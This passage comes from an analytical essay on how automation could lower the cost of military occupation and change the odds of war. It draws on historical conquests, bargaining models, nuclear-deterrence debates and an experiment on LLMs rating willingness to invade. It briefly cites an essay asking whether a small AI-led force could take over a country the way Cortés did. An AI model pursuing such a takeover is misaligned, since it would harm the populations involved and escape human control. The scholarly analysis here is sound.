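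His article became the source of a rule that success takes 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants, although he called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive" and noted that they did not all end in success. *Troop Density*, McGrath's historical study for the US Army, found questionable assumptions behind the figure. By then the figure had become politically important. Before the invasion of Iraq, General Eric Shinseki told Congress that stabilising the country would take several hundred thousand troops, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, called this "wildly off the mark". Iraq had about 25 million people at the time, so the rule gives 500,000 troops.

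*Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (Woodford 2016) reviews later tests of the rule, which give it little support. Jeffrey Friedman, using data on 173 insurgencies, found no evidence of a threshold at 20 troops per 1,000 inhabitants. In his model, going from 5 to 80 troops per 1,000 raised the probability of success by less than 15 percent. In 2009, one study by US Army analysts dropped troop density because it had no significant link with the outcome, while another set the minimum at 2.8 per 1,000.

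The Institute for Defense Analyses, which advises the Pentagon, found a link between troop density and success. It counted only the people living where the fighting took place, and scored some indecisive wars as successes. On that basis, 20 to 25 troops per 1,000 residents were associated with a 50–60% chance of success, and more than 40 with a chance above 75%. The US Army included a benchmark of 20 per 1,000 in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual, but by 2014 its manuals no longer contained one.

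Troop density is therefore useful for estimating an occupation's cost, but much less useful for predicting its success. The risk of failure is also part of k, and if Friedman is right, an occupier can't reduce it much by sending more soldiers. Popular support may matter more. The Dupuy Institute, a military research group, compared the numbers of government troops and insurgents in 109 conflicts. Against broadly popular insurgencies, governments lost every time they had five troops or fewer per insurgent, and won three quarters of the time with ten or more. Where the insurgency had only a narrow political basis, the ratio made little difference as long as it favoured the government.

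### When local allies hold the country

An occupier doesn't have to supply all the soldiers and police itself. In Malaya, about 71,000 of the roughly 111,000 soldiers and police Quinlivan counted were local police or special constables. The Spanish conquests in the Americas relied far more on local help.

Kokotajlo (2020) describes the Spanish and Portuguese conquests in an essay for the research group AI Impacts. He isn't a historian and mainly wants to know whether a small AI-led force could take over in a similar way, so the essay is better evidence for the outline of events than for their causes. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. When he took the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spaniards, roughly 1% of his army or less, and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca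 empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and gave orders through him, and the Spanish later ruled through puppets. Smallpox and a civil war among the Incas helped, but Kokotajlo doesn't think they were essential, because the Portuguese seized ports around the Indian Ocean at about the same time without either advantage. The Portuguese usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and kept their costs down by holding harbours instead of whole empires.

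Local allies usually want something in return for their help, and any share of the prize they get counts towards k, even if the conqueror sends few soldiers. In Mexico, the Spanish later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

Allies can change sides as well. Manco Inca, the main puppet ruler in Peru, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. He failed to retake the capital, and his followers drifted away. Even so, the Spanish did not control all of Peru until 1572, forty years after Pizarro's arrival.

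## What automation would cheapen and which costs would remain

Cortés and Pizarro made up for a shortage of soldiers by finding local allies. A modern conqueror could use machines instead. He or she wouldn't have to share the gains with them, and wouldn't need to worry about them switching sides unless someone hacked them.

In *Democracy and Robots*, a set of slides from 2018, Gartzke warns of a possible "second colonial era". A state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and he expects it to take when taking is cheap. In his later article, he says the labour that occupation requires appears to have helped end European colonialism. Bombers and submarines saved labour in battle but were little use for controlling crowds. Cheap ground robots could patrol and do other routine occupation work, perhaps controlled by operators at home. Israel had already used remotely controlled machines to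 patrol its borders.

He expects states to undertake such occupations more for strategy than for plunder. A strong state could topple a government that defied it and then stay, as in Iraq "but with more patience". A few places might become so cheap to govern that taking their goods would be more profitable than trading for them. Like Brooks, he makes an exception for economies built on knowledge work.

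Gartzke argues for the direction of this change but doesn't estimate its size. Automation should also make manufacturing at home cheaper, which weakens the motive for seizing another country's factories. But no factory can make crude oil or copper ore, so the argument is more convincing for raw materials.

### How far each part of the cost could fall

The occupation cost k has several parts, and they needn't all fall at the same time. The table uses invented numbers to divide a k of 0.40 into four parts. In the middle column, machines replace most of the occupier's own staff. In the last column, they also replace the local workforce.

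| Part of the occupation cost | Before automation | Machines replace the occupier's staff | Machines also replace local workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers and police | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Surveillance | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Administration | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Output lost because people resist or leave | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Total k | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Width W in the running example | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

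Cutting the cost of soldiers and police by nine tenths would be hard. An American soldier in Iraq cost roughly $900,000 a year, so a machine would have to cover the same post for $90,000. One deployed soldier supervising every ten machines would use up that whole amount, so supervisors would have to work from their home country or oversee many more machines each. Machines, however, don't need time at home between deployments. If each machine spent a fifth of its time under repair, five machines could keep four in service, while an army with a fifth of its soldiers deployed has four at home for every one in place.

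In 2019 Gartzke thought that combat still required human judgement on the spot. Robots had mostly taken over precise, repetitive tasks, and people kept many unskilled jobs because they cost less than robots. Occupation includes repetitive work, such as patrolling a fence, but also less routine work, such as identifying the guerrillas in a village. An occupier that can't identify them will need many more guards, human or machine.

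Automated surveillance could help an occupier keep control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined records of Chinese government contracts with data on social unrest since the early 2010s. It found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. This is evidence that automated surveillance helps a government keep control, but it doesn't show how much the police saved. China was also watching its own citizens, with local officers and identity records already in place, and a foreign army might have neither.

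An occupier may already spend little on administration if local officials cooperate, as they did in Vichy France. Automation would help most where officials refuse. Software could translate orders, assess taxes and issue rations, so a strike by civil servants would harm the occupier less.

A strike by miners or oil workers would also matter less if machines could do their jobs, which is why the lost output in the table falls to zero. But automation wouldn't make an advanced economy a tempting target. A conqueror whose AI could replace the engineers who fled could use the same AI at home, so it would have little reason to invade.

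### What else the machines could do

A robot guarding a pipeline can't also work in a factory. The two opposite effects in Coe and Markowitz's *Crude Calculations* therefore apply to machines too: an occupier needs fewer of the better ones, but gives up more by sending each abroad. If holding a territory takes N workers or machines, each of which could produce w a year elsewhere, and the territory yields Y a year, then

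k = N × w / Y

Suppose the territory yields $100 billion a year and holding it takes 400,000 people who could each produce $100,000 a year at home. The occupier loses $40 billion a year in output, so k, the cost as a share of the yield, is 0.40. Now suppose general-purpose robots do four times as much as a person, both on patrol and in factories. The occupier needs 100,000 of them, but each could produce $400,000 a year at home, so k is still 0.40. If the robots were four times better on patrol but no better in factories, k would fall to 0.10.

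Unlike soldiers, the robots A sends abroad can be replaced by building more. If it costs $50,000 a year to build and run another one, then sending a robot abroad costs A only $50,000 a year, even if it was doing $400,000 worth of work. The 100,000 robots then cost $5 billion a year, and k is 0.05. The cost is $400,000 per robot only while a shortage of chips, electricity or materials limits how many A can build. Coe and Markowitz's explanation for the decline of conquest is therefore weakest when machines are plentiful.

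The value of the prize may change as well. If cheap machines make minerals scarce relative to labour, Y rises and k falls further.

### Cheap drones and attacks on civilians

People under occupation can use automation too. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) report that Ukraine's armed forces have deployed, at scale, AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These models run on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip. Their main argument is that restricting exports of advanced chips won't stop other countries from getting useful military AI. This implies that a poor country's army could have it too.

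Ukraine is a state with an army and open borders to friendly countries, whereas people under occupation would have to smuggle parts or assemble drones in secret while the occupier searched for them with its own machines. The effect on k would depend on how often they succeeded. If a patrol robot costs $100,000 and lasts ten years, replacing it costs $10,000 a year. If resisters destroy each robot after a year on average, the cost rises to $100,000 a year, more than the $90,000 target for a whole post.

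Resisters may also stop attacking the occupier's forces altogether. Gartzke argues that destroying machines puts little pressure on a rich state, which can replace them and uses them partly because it is sensitive to casualties. He recalls that the Somali warlord Mohamed Farrah Aidid got President Clinton to withdraw from Mogadishu by killing 18 Americans. An opponent with no soldiers to shoot at must either accept defeat or attack other targets, such as leaders, supply lines, allies and civilians.

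Even when both sides have robot armies, the side whose robots lose can refuse to give in. In 1945, Japan had lost most of its military power and industry, but its leaders were still preparing to defend the country. Gartzke credits the atomic bombs with changing their plans.

The costly lottery treats a beaten side as finished, so it leaves out the harm that side can still do. In *The Power to Hurt*, Slantchev (2003) instead models war as a series of offers, with the option of fighting after each refusal. Fighting brings only costs and both sides are fully informed, yet they may still fight for several rounds because each expects a worse settlement if it stops early. He distinguishes a side's ability to impose costs from its ability to bear them, and concludes that losing the ability to hurt the enemy is a major reason to stop. Destroying B's army may therefore not end the war if B can still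 strike A's cities.

The cost of attacks that continue after A has won belongs in k. If they cost A a tenth of the prize, a k of 0.05 becomes 0.15, and cheaper patrol robots won't bring it back down. Not every defeated people would keep attacking. Gartzke expects less determined opponents to concede, and those unwilling to target civilians to lose. A may also be hard to reach because it is far away or guards its borders well. His article contains both the case for cheap occupation and a good reason to doubt that it would stay cheap against a determined enemy.

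### Damage, trade and punishment

Even if A could occupy for nothing, fighting would still damage the land being fought over. Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied 60 economies over 150 years in *The Price of War*. In a war of average intensity, output in the country where the fighting took place fell by almost 10% relative to its earlier trend, and consumer prices rose by about 20%. Such figures are hard to interpret because economic trouble can also cause wars, but the estimates hardly changed when the researchers looked only at interstate wars that had not begun for short-run economic reasons.

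Let d be the share of the prize that fighting destroys, whoever wins. A winning A now keeps 1 − d − k_A, a winning B keeps 1 − d − k_B, and the width of the bargaining range is

W = f_A + f_B + p·k_A + (1 − p)·k_B + d

The fighting costs f_A and f_B must now exclude damage to the prize, or the formula would count it twice. If output stays 10% lower permanently, d is 0.10, and the range in the running example is 0.20 wide at k = 0 instead of 0.10. If output recovers after ten years, and A and B discount future income by 5% a year, d is about 0.04. An automated invasion might also do less damage than the wars in the data, many of which involved mass armies.

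B can deliberately make the damage worse, for example by rigging its oil wells with explosives. If A expects a losing B to destroy another fifth of the prize, winning is worth 0.20 less to A. At even odds, the least A will accept falls by 0.10. The threat works only if A believes it, and a defeated government might prefer to leave the wells alone in return for better treatment.

War also disrupts trade. Federle and colleagues found that output fell by 2% in third countries that had imported goods worth 3% of their GDP from the country where the war took place. In countries fighting abroad, output did not fall on average, probably because of military spending. But Federle and colleagues warn that output can rise in wartime while people become worse off. If A did lose 2% of its output, and its economy were ten times the size of the prize's, the loss would equal a fifth of the prize's yearly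 output. Over five years, with the same discounting, that would add about 0.04 to f_A.

Other states may punish a conqueror. Sanctions that last as long as A holds the land reduce the value of winning, just as an occupation cost does, but robots don't lessen the losses from sanctions. If sanctions cost A a share s of the prize, they widen the bargaining range by p·s. A coalition that comes to B's defence, as one did for Kuwait, reduces A's chance of keeping the prize.

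### Nuclear retaliation

Against a nuclear-armed state, all these costs are small compared with retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the other side's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. To add occupation (a step not in the paper), set the value of the prize to 1 and subtract k from it. A then gains from a strike only if

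π > (D + I) / (1 − k + D)

If retaliation would cost A ten times the value of the prize and the strike itself costs 0.05, A would have to be 94.8% sure of success at k = 0.40 and 91.4% sure at k = 0. If retaliation would cost a hundred times the value of the prize, the figures are 99.5% and 99.1%. Free occupation makes little difference here, so the decision to strike depends mainly on whether AI could make a disarming strike nearly certain to work.

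*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that AI might weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing submarines, locating mobile launchers or making missile defence effective. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might be able to disable command systems or the nuclear weapons themselves especially quickly.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI would let an attacker destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, they stressed that the attacker would have to find all of those forces at once. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and it hides in tens of millions of square miles of ocean that radar can't penetrate. States with weaker AI can respond by playing recorded submarine noise, hanging nets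 over roads or building dummy launchers. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, because British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country has been destroyed. An attacker also can't rehearse the whole strike against the real target.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies in effect that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than impossible. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for less than the defender must spend to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 for one side only, that side can afford more interceptors than the other can afford missiles. He thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, making it affordable to build radar satellites that spot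 submarines' wakes, underwater drones that follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

A tenfold cut in costs would need savings almost everywhere. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale cites, research and development and office costs make up between 49% and 69% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by about half to two thirds. To reach a tenfold cut, the remaining costs, which include welding, assembly and parts, would have to fall by 68% to 80%. Some of that is plausible. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, mostly for research and testing, while its parts may cost only a few thousand.

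Defenders with cheap interceptors also have to deal with cheap decoys. Winter-Levy notes that a decoy is often much cheaper than an interceptor, and that even a $100,000 interceptor is too expensive to waste on a $10,000 decoy. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND scholar Edward Geist expects AI to improve deception in general and so help deterrence survive.

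These countermeasures take time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that strategic defence systems generally take very long to change, so a state might be unable to keep up if science suddenly sped up. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could change their conclusion. The danger would be greatest if the advance came from better analysis of data that A already collects, since B might not notice it. B would almost certainly notice the satellites and interceptors in Pimpale's scenario, and would have some years to respond.

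An attacker might also settle for less than complete success. American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, although many academics hold that destroying 90% of an arsenal is pointless because the remaining 10% would still be devastating. In the formula, a strike that reliably destroyed 90% of the arsenal might reduce D from 100 to 10, and the certainty A needs at k = 0 from 99.1% to 91.4%, a much larger change than free occupation brings.

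### A nuclear-armed rival and a weak neighbour

In the running example, the odds are even and fighting costs each side 0.05. Adding a 10% chance that the war turns nuclear and costs each side ten times the value of the prize raises each side's expected fighting cost by 1. War is then worth less than nothing to both, so either would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The bargaining range already covers every possible division, so cutting k from 0.40 to 0 does not change it. Winter-Levy says the outcome of such disputes depends mostly on which side cares more and will run the greater risk.

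The occupation cost matters again only when the nuclear risk is very low. If A holds none of the prize and occupation is free, A would be tempted to fight once the chance of a nuclear exchange fell below 4.5%. With k at 0.40, the chance would have to be below 2.5%. These thresholds would be higher if the prize were B's entire country, because the damage would be smaller relative to the prize, but B would also be much more likely to use its weapons.

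Now suppose B is a weak neighbour with valuable oil and no nuclear weapons. A would win with probability 0.9, fighting costs each side 0.05, and the war would destroy a tenth of the prize. B already governs the country, so k_B = 0. B can pay A in oil, so a deal doesn't require A to govern anything. The table gives the bargaining range for both rivals, with W in parentheses. The last row adds sanctions that would cost A half the value of the prize if it won and kept the country.

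| Opponent | k_A = 0.40 | k_A = 0.05 | k_A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed rival (k_B = k_A) | 0 to 1 (1) | 0 to 1 (1) | 0 to 1 (1) |
| Weak neighbour, no sanctions | 0.40 to 0.96 (0.56) | 0.715 to 0.96 (0.245) | 0.76 to 0.96 (0.20) |
| Weak neighbour, sanctions of 0.50 | 0 to 0.96 (0.96) | 0.265 to 0.96 (0.695) | 0.31 to 0.96 (0.65) |

Without sanctions, A can credibly demand 40% of the oil from B even at k_A = 0.40, and more than 70% at k_A = 0.05. With sanctions, A has no reason to attack at k_A = 0.40 even if B gives it nothing, but at k_A = 0.05 it will fight unless it gets at least 26.5%.

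To keep B safe without any payment, the sanctions would have to cost A about 44% of the prize's value when k_A is 0.40, 79% when it is 0.05, and 84% when occupation is free. Automation would thus make a weak country's independence depend much more on what other states are willing to do for it.

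## Whether cheaper war means more war

When occupation gets cheaper, A can demand more from a weak neighbour, B. In the examples so far, B has always conceded and avoided war because A knew exactly how much B would give up before fighting. In a real crisis A has to guess, and B wants A to believe that it would fight over even a small demand. When one side has private information (knowledge that the other lacks and that it may have reason to misstate), lower costs can make war more likely, as many people assume. Whether they do depends on whose costs fall and on how much the two sides still don't know about each other.

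Fearon adds this uncertainty to his game, in which A makes one final demand and B either accepts it or goes to war. The more A demands, the more it gets if B accepts, but the more likely B is to refuse. A could avoid war by demanding so little that even the most warlike B would accept. But as Powell notes, the best choice in this kind of trade-off usually carries some risk of war.

### When A doesn't know what war would cost B

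Suppose both sides know the odds, p, but only B knows its own cost of war. As far as A can tell, this cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and C. If A demands p + t, B fights whenever its cost is below t, which has probability t/C. On average A gets

(1 − t/C)(p + t) + (t/C)(p − c_A)

This is highest when t = (C − c_A)/2, and the chance of war is then

(1 − c_A/C)/2

The formula follows from a more general result in Fearon's appendix. If A's own cost is C or more, A demands only p and there is no war.

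The table applies the formula to the running example. At k = 0.40, war costs A 0.25, and it costs B the same on average, so C is 0.50. At k = 0, each of these costs falls to 0.05, so C falls to 0.10.

| What changes | A's cost | B's cost (range) | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (k = 0.40 for both) | 0.25 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.625 | 25% |
| Only A's cost falls | 0.05 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.725 | 45% |
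| Only B's cost falls | 0.25 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Both fall in proportion | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.525 | 25% |

The common view is right only in the second row, where A has less to fear from a refusal, so it demands more and B refuses more often. When only B's cost falls, A can gain at most 0.10 by pushing B to its limit, while a war would cost A 0.25, so A takes no risk. *High Valuations, Uncertainty, and War* (Malone and Spaniel 2021) reports a related result, that caring more about the prize can make war less likely when a state is unsure of its opponent's material costs. If B cares more about the prize, B's costs shrink relative to the prize's value, as in the third row.

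When all costs fall in proportion, A's possible gain shrinks as much as its possible loss, and the chance of war stays the same. But this requires A's uncertainty about B to shrink too, which cheaper occupation may not bring about. Suppose both sides know k, and A is unsure only about B's fighting cost, f_B, which could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. Let b be the part of B's cost that A knows, here (1 − p)k, and let U be the range of the part it doesn't know. The same steps give a chance of war of

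(1 − (c_A + b)/U)/2

or zero if c_A + b is more than U. At k = 0.40 the known costs add up to 0.45, far more than the 0.10 that A is unsure about, so A makes a safe demand. It still does so at k = 0.05. At k = 0 the known costs are only 0.05, and the chance of war is 25%. In this version, cheaper occupation makes war more likely because it removes costs that both sides knew about and leaves the uncertainty as it was.

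Scholars who study trade and war have had a similar disagreement. *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War* (2008) concludes that the trade two countries would lose by fighting makes war between them less likely, even when they are unsure about each other. Gartzke and two co-authors had used a game-theoretic model in 2001 to reject that argument. As the table shows, such models can give different results depending on whether the uncertainty changes along with the costs.

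### When B knows the odds better than A

Now suppose both sides know the costs, but B knows more about the odds, perhaps because it has tested its air defences in secret. A knows only that its own chance of winning, p, is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width S. If the interval is centred on even odds and S is 0.20, p is between 0.40 and 0.60. B fights if p is too low to justify A's demand.

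Let q be the chance that B refuses. To raise q by one percentage point, A has to demand 0.01 × S more. It gets this extra amount if B still accepts, which has probability of about 1 − q. But there is a 1% chance that the higher demand turns a deal into a war. A then loses the whole width of the bargaining range, W, because it would have received p + c_B and now gets only p − c_A. A therefore keeps raising its demand until (1 − q) × S equals W, and the chance of war is

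q = 1 − W/S

If W is at least as large as S, A takes no risk of war. For example, if S = 0.20 and W = 0.50, A would gain 0.002 by accepting the first 1% risk of war but lose 0.005. If W were 0.10, A would lose only 0.001.

The next table treats the total cost of war as fixed at W and shows the chance of war for three values of S.

| Occupation cost k | Width W | S = 0.10 | S = 0.20 | S = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
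| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 50% | 75% |

These figures are slightly too high where k is above zero, because a side that must pay for an occupation gains less from better odds. Correcting for this lowers the 25% at k = 0.05 to 21%.

With S = 0.20, occupation can become much cheaper without changing the chance of war, but once k falls below 0.10, the chance rises quickly. With S = 0.10, there is no war even when occupation is free. The width of the bargaining range therefore matters only relative to A's uncertainty about B's strength.

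As W approaches zero, the chance of war approaches 100%, whereas in the first formula it never exceeds 50%. This is because a B that accepts a demand is one that A would probably have beaten, so if fighting costs almost nothing, A would rather fight than settle for less than it could have won. Each war also wastes less. The expected loss is W × (1 − W/S), which for S = 0.20 is 0.0375 at k = 0.05 and 0.05 at k = 0. If W fell to 0.02, the chance of war would be 90% but the expected loss only 0.018.

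Fearon doubts that leaders learn about an opponent's strength from its stubbornness, but he says they very commonly revise their view of its willingness to fight. His doubt therefore applies mainly to this second case.

B may also have to spend resources to find out how strong it is. States hold secret exercises and test weapons to learn this, and one aim of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) extend the final-demand game by letting B choose whether to learn its strength. Both formulas above follow from their model if B already knows its strength.

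Suppose that B can test its strength at a cost of 0.01, that A can't tell whether B has done so, and that S is 0.20. Their equations then give an 11% chance of war at W = 0.50, 30% at W = 0.15 and 50% at W = 0.10. Some risk remains even when war is costly. If A always made a safe demand, B wouldn't test its strength. A would then demand more, which would make testing worthwhile again. If testing cost B more than 0.025, B would never do it and there would be no war.

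Gibilisco and colleagues also find that more uncertainty can make war less likely. This happens only when the uncertainty is large and at least partly about B's costs, and when testing is moderately expensive. Greater uncertainty then gives B more reason to test, and B may discover that it should accept a low offer it would otherwise have refused. When the uncertainty is entirely about who would win, increasing it never reduces the chance of war.

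### New weapons and disagreement about strength

New military technology may increase S, the uncertainty about who would win. In *Learning When to Fight*, Tchaouchev (2025) gives three reasons why states can judge the same weapon differently: its value in combat is hard to test in peacetime, each army develops its own way of using it, and officers may praise or dismiss it to protect their budgets. Before 1940 the French army seems to have known that Germany was changing how it used tanks. But France used its own tanks to support infantry, and it expected German armour to move slowly enough for France to mobilise and stop it.

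Tchaouchev tests whether war becomes less common once a weapon's effectiveness is known. In 1453 Ottoman cannons broke through the walls of Constantinople, then thought to be the most sophisticated fortifications in Europe. Cannons had improved greatly in the decades before, but many Europeans still believed that their walls could withstand them. Detailed reports of the siege took longer to reach places further from Constantinople, so Tchaouchev compares nearer and more distant places before and after the city fell, measuring distance by transport costs. His data cover 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463.

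In the decade after 1453, regions one standard deviation closer to Constantinople had about one fewer siege on average. The effect faded as the news reached everyone. Tchaouchev uses historical evidence and placebo tests to argue against another explanation, that nearer places stopped fighting each other to unite against the Ottomans.

When news spread that attacking had become easier, towns that had trusted their walls became readier to surrender. If easier attacks were enough to cause wars, the number of sieges should have risen, but it didn't. The study therefore suggests that fighting declined, but not that conquest did. It also tests only the effect of falling uncertainty, and doesn't show that the arrival of cannons had earlier caused more sieges.

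Automated occupation could bring a similar period of doubt, since nobody knows how well robots would control a hostile city. Suppose B already governs the land, so that k_B = 0, and B makes the final offer this time. Only A knows how well its machines work, so B thinks k_A is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.40. With the sides reversed, the formula for known and unknown costs gives a 14% chance of war. If B knew k_A, it would offer just enough to keep the peace, whether k_A was 0.05 or 0.40, so the risk in this example comes from B's uncertainty about whether A's occupation costs have fallen.

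A public demonstration could settle the question, but A might not want one. If its machines work badly, it would rather keep B uncertain. If they work well, showing them might help B find a way to defeat them.

### Robots as signals

In Fearon's model, letting B announce beforehand what it would fight over doesn't change the risk of war, provided that A doesn't choose its demand at random. This is because B would make whichever announcement led to the smallest demand, regardless of what it would actually fight over. On 18 July 1914 Jagow, the German secretary of state, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia couldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia.

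A signal is convincing only if a less determined state would be unwilling to send it. As examples, Fearon lists building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they weren't carried out. But some of these signals work by making war more likely, so they don't remove the danger of war.

Gartzke argues that robots make poor signals, because a state that risks only machines doesn't show that it cares much about the dispute. Suppose B would concede an extra 0.10 of the prize if it believed that A was determined. Even if A weren't determined, it would accept a loss of up to 0.10 to look as if it were, so a convincing signal must involve a larger loss. Sending soldiers who may die might be enough, but losing a few robots worth 0.02 wouldn't.

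A could send six times as many robots, at a cost of 0.12. Gartzke grants that losing robots reveals something if their owner values them, but he thinks it reveals less than losing soldiers because the losses are limited and easier to predict. A could also use the other signals on Fearon's list. For example, a president who publicly promises to hold a province takes the same political risk whether soldiers or machines guard it.

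Gartzke expects wars to last longer as a result. Battles between robots would show which side had the better machines, but not how much either side was willing to suffer. A weaker opponent would avoid decisive battles and try to outlast the stronger one, which would have trouble proving that it meant to stay. In earlier wars, stronger armies sometimes accepted tactical disadvantages to bring about a large battle, as the French did at Dien Bien Phu and the Americans at Khe Sanh.

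If a side must bear a certain total cost to convince its opponent that it is determined, the total cost of war may fall by less than the cost of each year of fighting. Suppose the side must lose 0.10 of the prize to be convincing. If fighting costs it 0.10 a year, this takes one year. If robots cut the cost to 0.02 a year, it takes five years, and the total is the same. The bargaining range would then not narrow.

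But uncertainty about resolve can't explain every long war. Powell cites data on 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985, which lasted about 15 months on average, with only 13 lasting three years or more. Long wars are much more common within states. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, which is usually long enough for the two sides to know each other well. An uprising against a robot garrison might resemble these civil wars and continue long after each side had learned how determined the other was.

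### Whether drones make force more common

Drones provide some evidence on what happens when using force puts fewer people at risk. In a one-off drone strike or surveillance flight, a state risks a machine instead of a pilot. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) argues that drones will lead states to use force more often but, contrary to a widespread fear, will not destabilise international politics.

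In *Wargame of Drones* (2018) he argues that replacing crewed aircraft with drones leads states to use force more often but helps keep crises from escalating. He tests this with what he calls comparative wargames. His 2025 book, *The Remote Revolution*, adds survey experiments and case studies of American and Israeli drone operations.

The book gives three reasons for the limited escalation. Drones collect intelligence that may help leaders avoid a larger conflict. A drone attack is less of an affront to the target's honour, so it is less likely to provoke an aggressive response. Leaders also retaliate less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. The publisher claims that Lin-Greenberg has "conclusively" proved drones to be far less destabilising than people think. This claim is too strong, because players in a wargame don't bear the consequences of their choices, and he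 studies the operations of only two countries.

In a 2026 talk described in *The Remote Revolution* (Vercesi 2026), Lin-Greenberg called the greater readiness to use force a "moral hazard effect" and the reduced escalation an "escalation control effect". He told MIT News, in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that leaders are becoming willing to use force in more situations, but that the confrontations "are not necessarily escalating".

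The costly lottery can't represent this combination, because its only outcomes are a deal and a war for the whole prize. Drones add smaller uses of force between these two. Some may replace a larger attack, while others may happen where a state would once have done nothing. The drone evidence therefore supports the view that cheaper force means more frequent force, but it has little bearing on conquest, since a state can't occupy a province with a single strike. The finding about retaliation may be more relevant to occupation. If leaders respond mildly to the loss of a drone, an occupier might also respond mildly when resisters destroy a patrol robot.

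Gartzke is less consistent about how often states will fight. He concludes that cheaper fighting will make conflict more frequent but less decisive, yet elsewhere in the article he expects automation mainly to move conflict from one place to another. The weaker side gives in without a fight where everyone can see that the side with robots would win, but the side with robots may now fight where it wasn't previously worth it. The final-demand model fits better with the prediction that conflict will move, because it allows war only where A is unsure how B will respond. A count of wars would also miss the concessions that weaker states make to avoid war.

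### How a language model weighs costs and odds

Governments may also ask AI models for advice on whether to use force. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini five invented crises, including a humanitarian intervention and an attack on a self-governing island. The model played a national leader and rated its willingness to order an invasion from 0 to 100. Each crisis included seven facts with two possible values each, making 128 combinations. Chupilkin ran every combination 100 times in each crisis, for a total of 64,000 answers.

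The average score was 34.9, and about a fifth of the answers were above 50. The table shows how much each change moved the score on average.

| Change in the description | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Domestic support rises from 25% to 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of a quick victory rises from 30% or less to 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation becomes universal instead of limited | −8.9 |
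| The invader's own deaths in the first month rise from 1,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss rises from 2% of GDP or less to 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the first month rise from 5,000 or fewer to 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
| The window of opportunity is closing | +1.1 |

Chupilkin finds it concerning that costs affect the advice less than odds and domestic support do. But the size of each effect depends on the values he chose. In the costly lottery, raising A's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.70 adds 0.40 to the value of war if the occupation cost is zero. Cutting the occupation cost from 0.40 to 0 adds only 0.20 at even odds. A careful adviser could therefore also respond more to the change in odds than to the change in cost. The weight on domestic support is harder to defend this way, since the costly lottery has no term for it. That weight gives automation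 a second way to affect the advice, because voters may be more willing to support a war in which few of their own soldiers would die.

Costs had larger effects when victory was likely. Heavy military losses lowered the score by 10.4 points in that case, and by 4.8 points when victory was unlikely. This is probably partly because scores were already low when victory was unlikely, so they had less room to fall.

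The experiment left out the cost of occupation, although three of the five plans involved seizing a capital and installing a new government. The model could also choose only whether to invade. It couldn't make a demand or accept a compromise, so its answers compare war only with doing nothing and don't show how much risk of war it would accept for a better deal.

Chupilkin repeated one of the crises, a war over spheres of influence, with four other models and calls the results remarkably consistent. High domestic support raised every model's score, but the models otherwise differed a great deal. The average score was 2.1 for GPT-4o and 39.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A high chance of victory raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 24.9 points but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 7.7. Heavy military losses lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 16.7 points and GPT-4o's by less than one. Developers have since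 replaced all five models, and the differences among them make the results a poor guide to how newer models would answer.

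## How small a shift in power is enough when war is cheap

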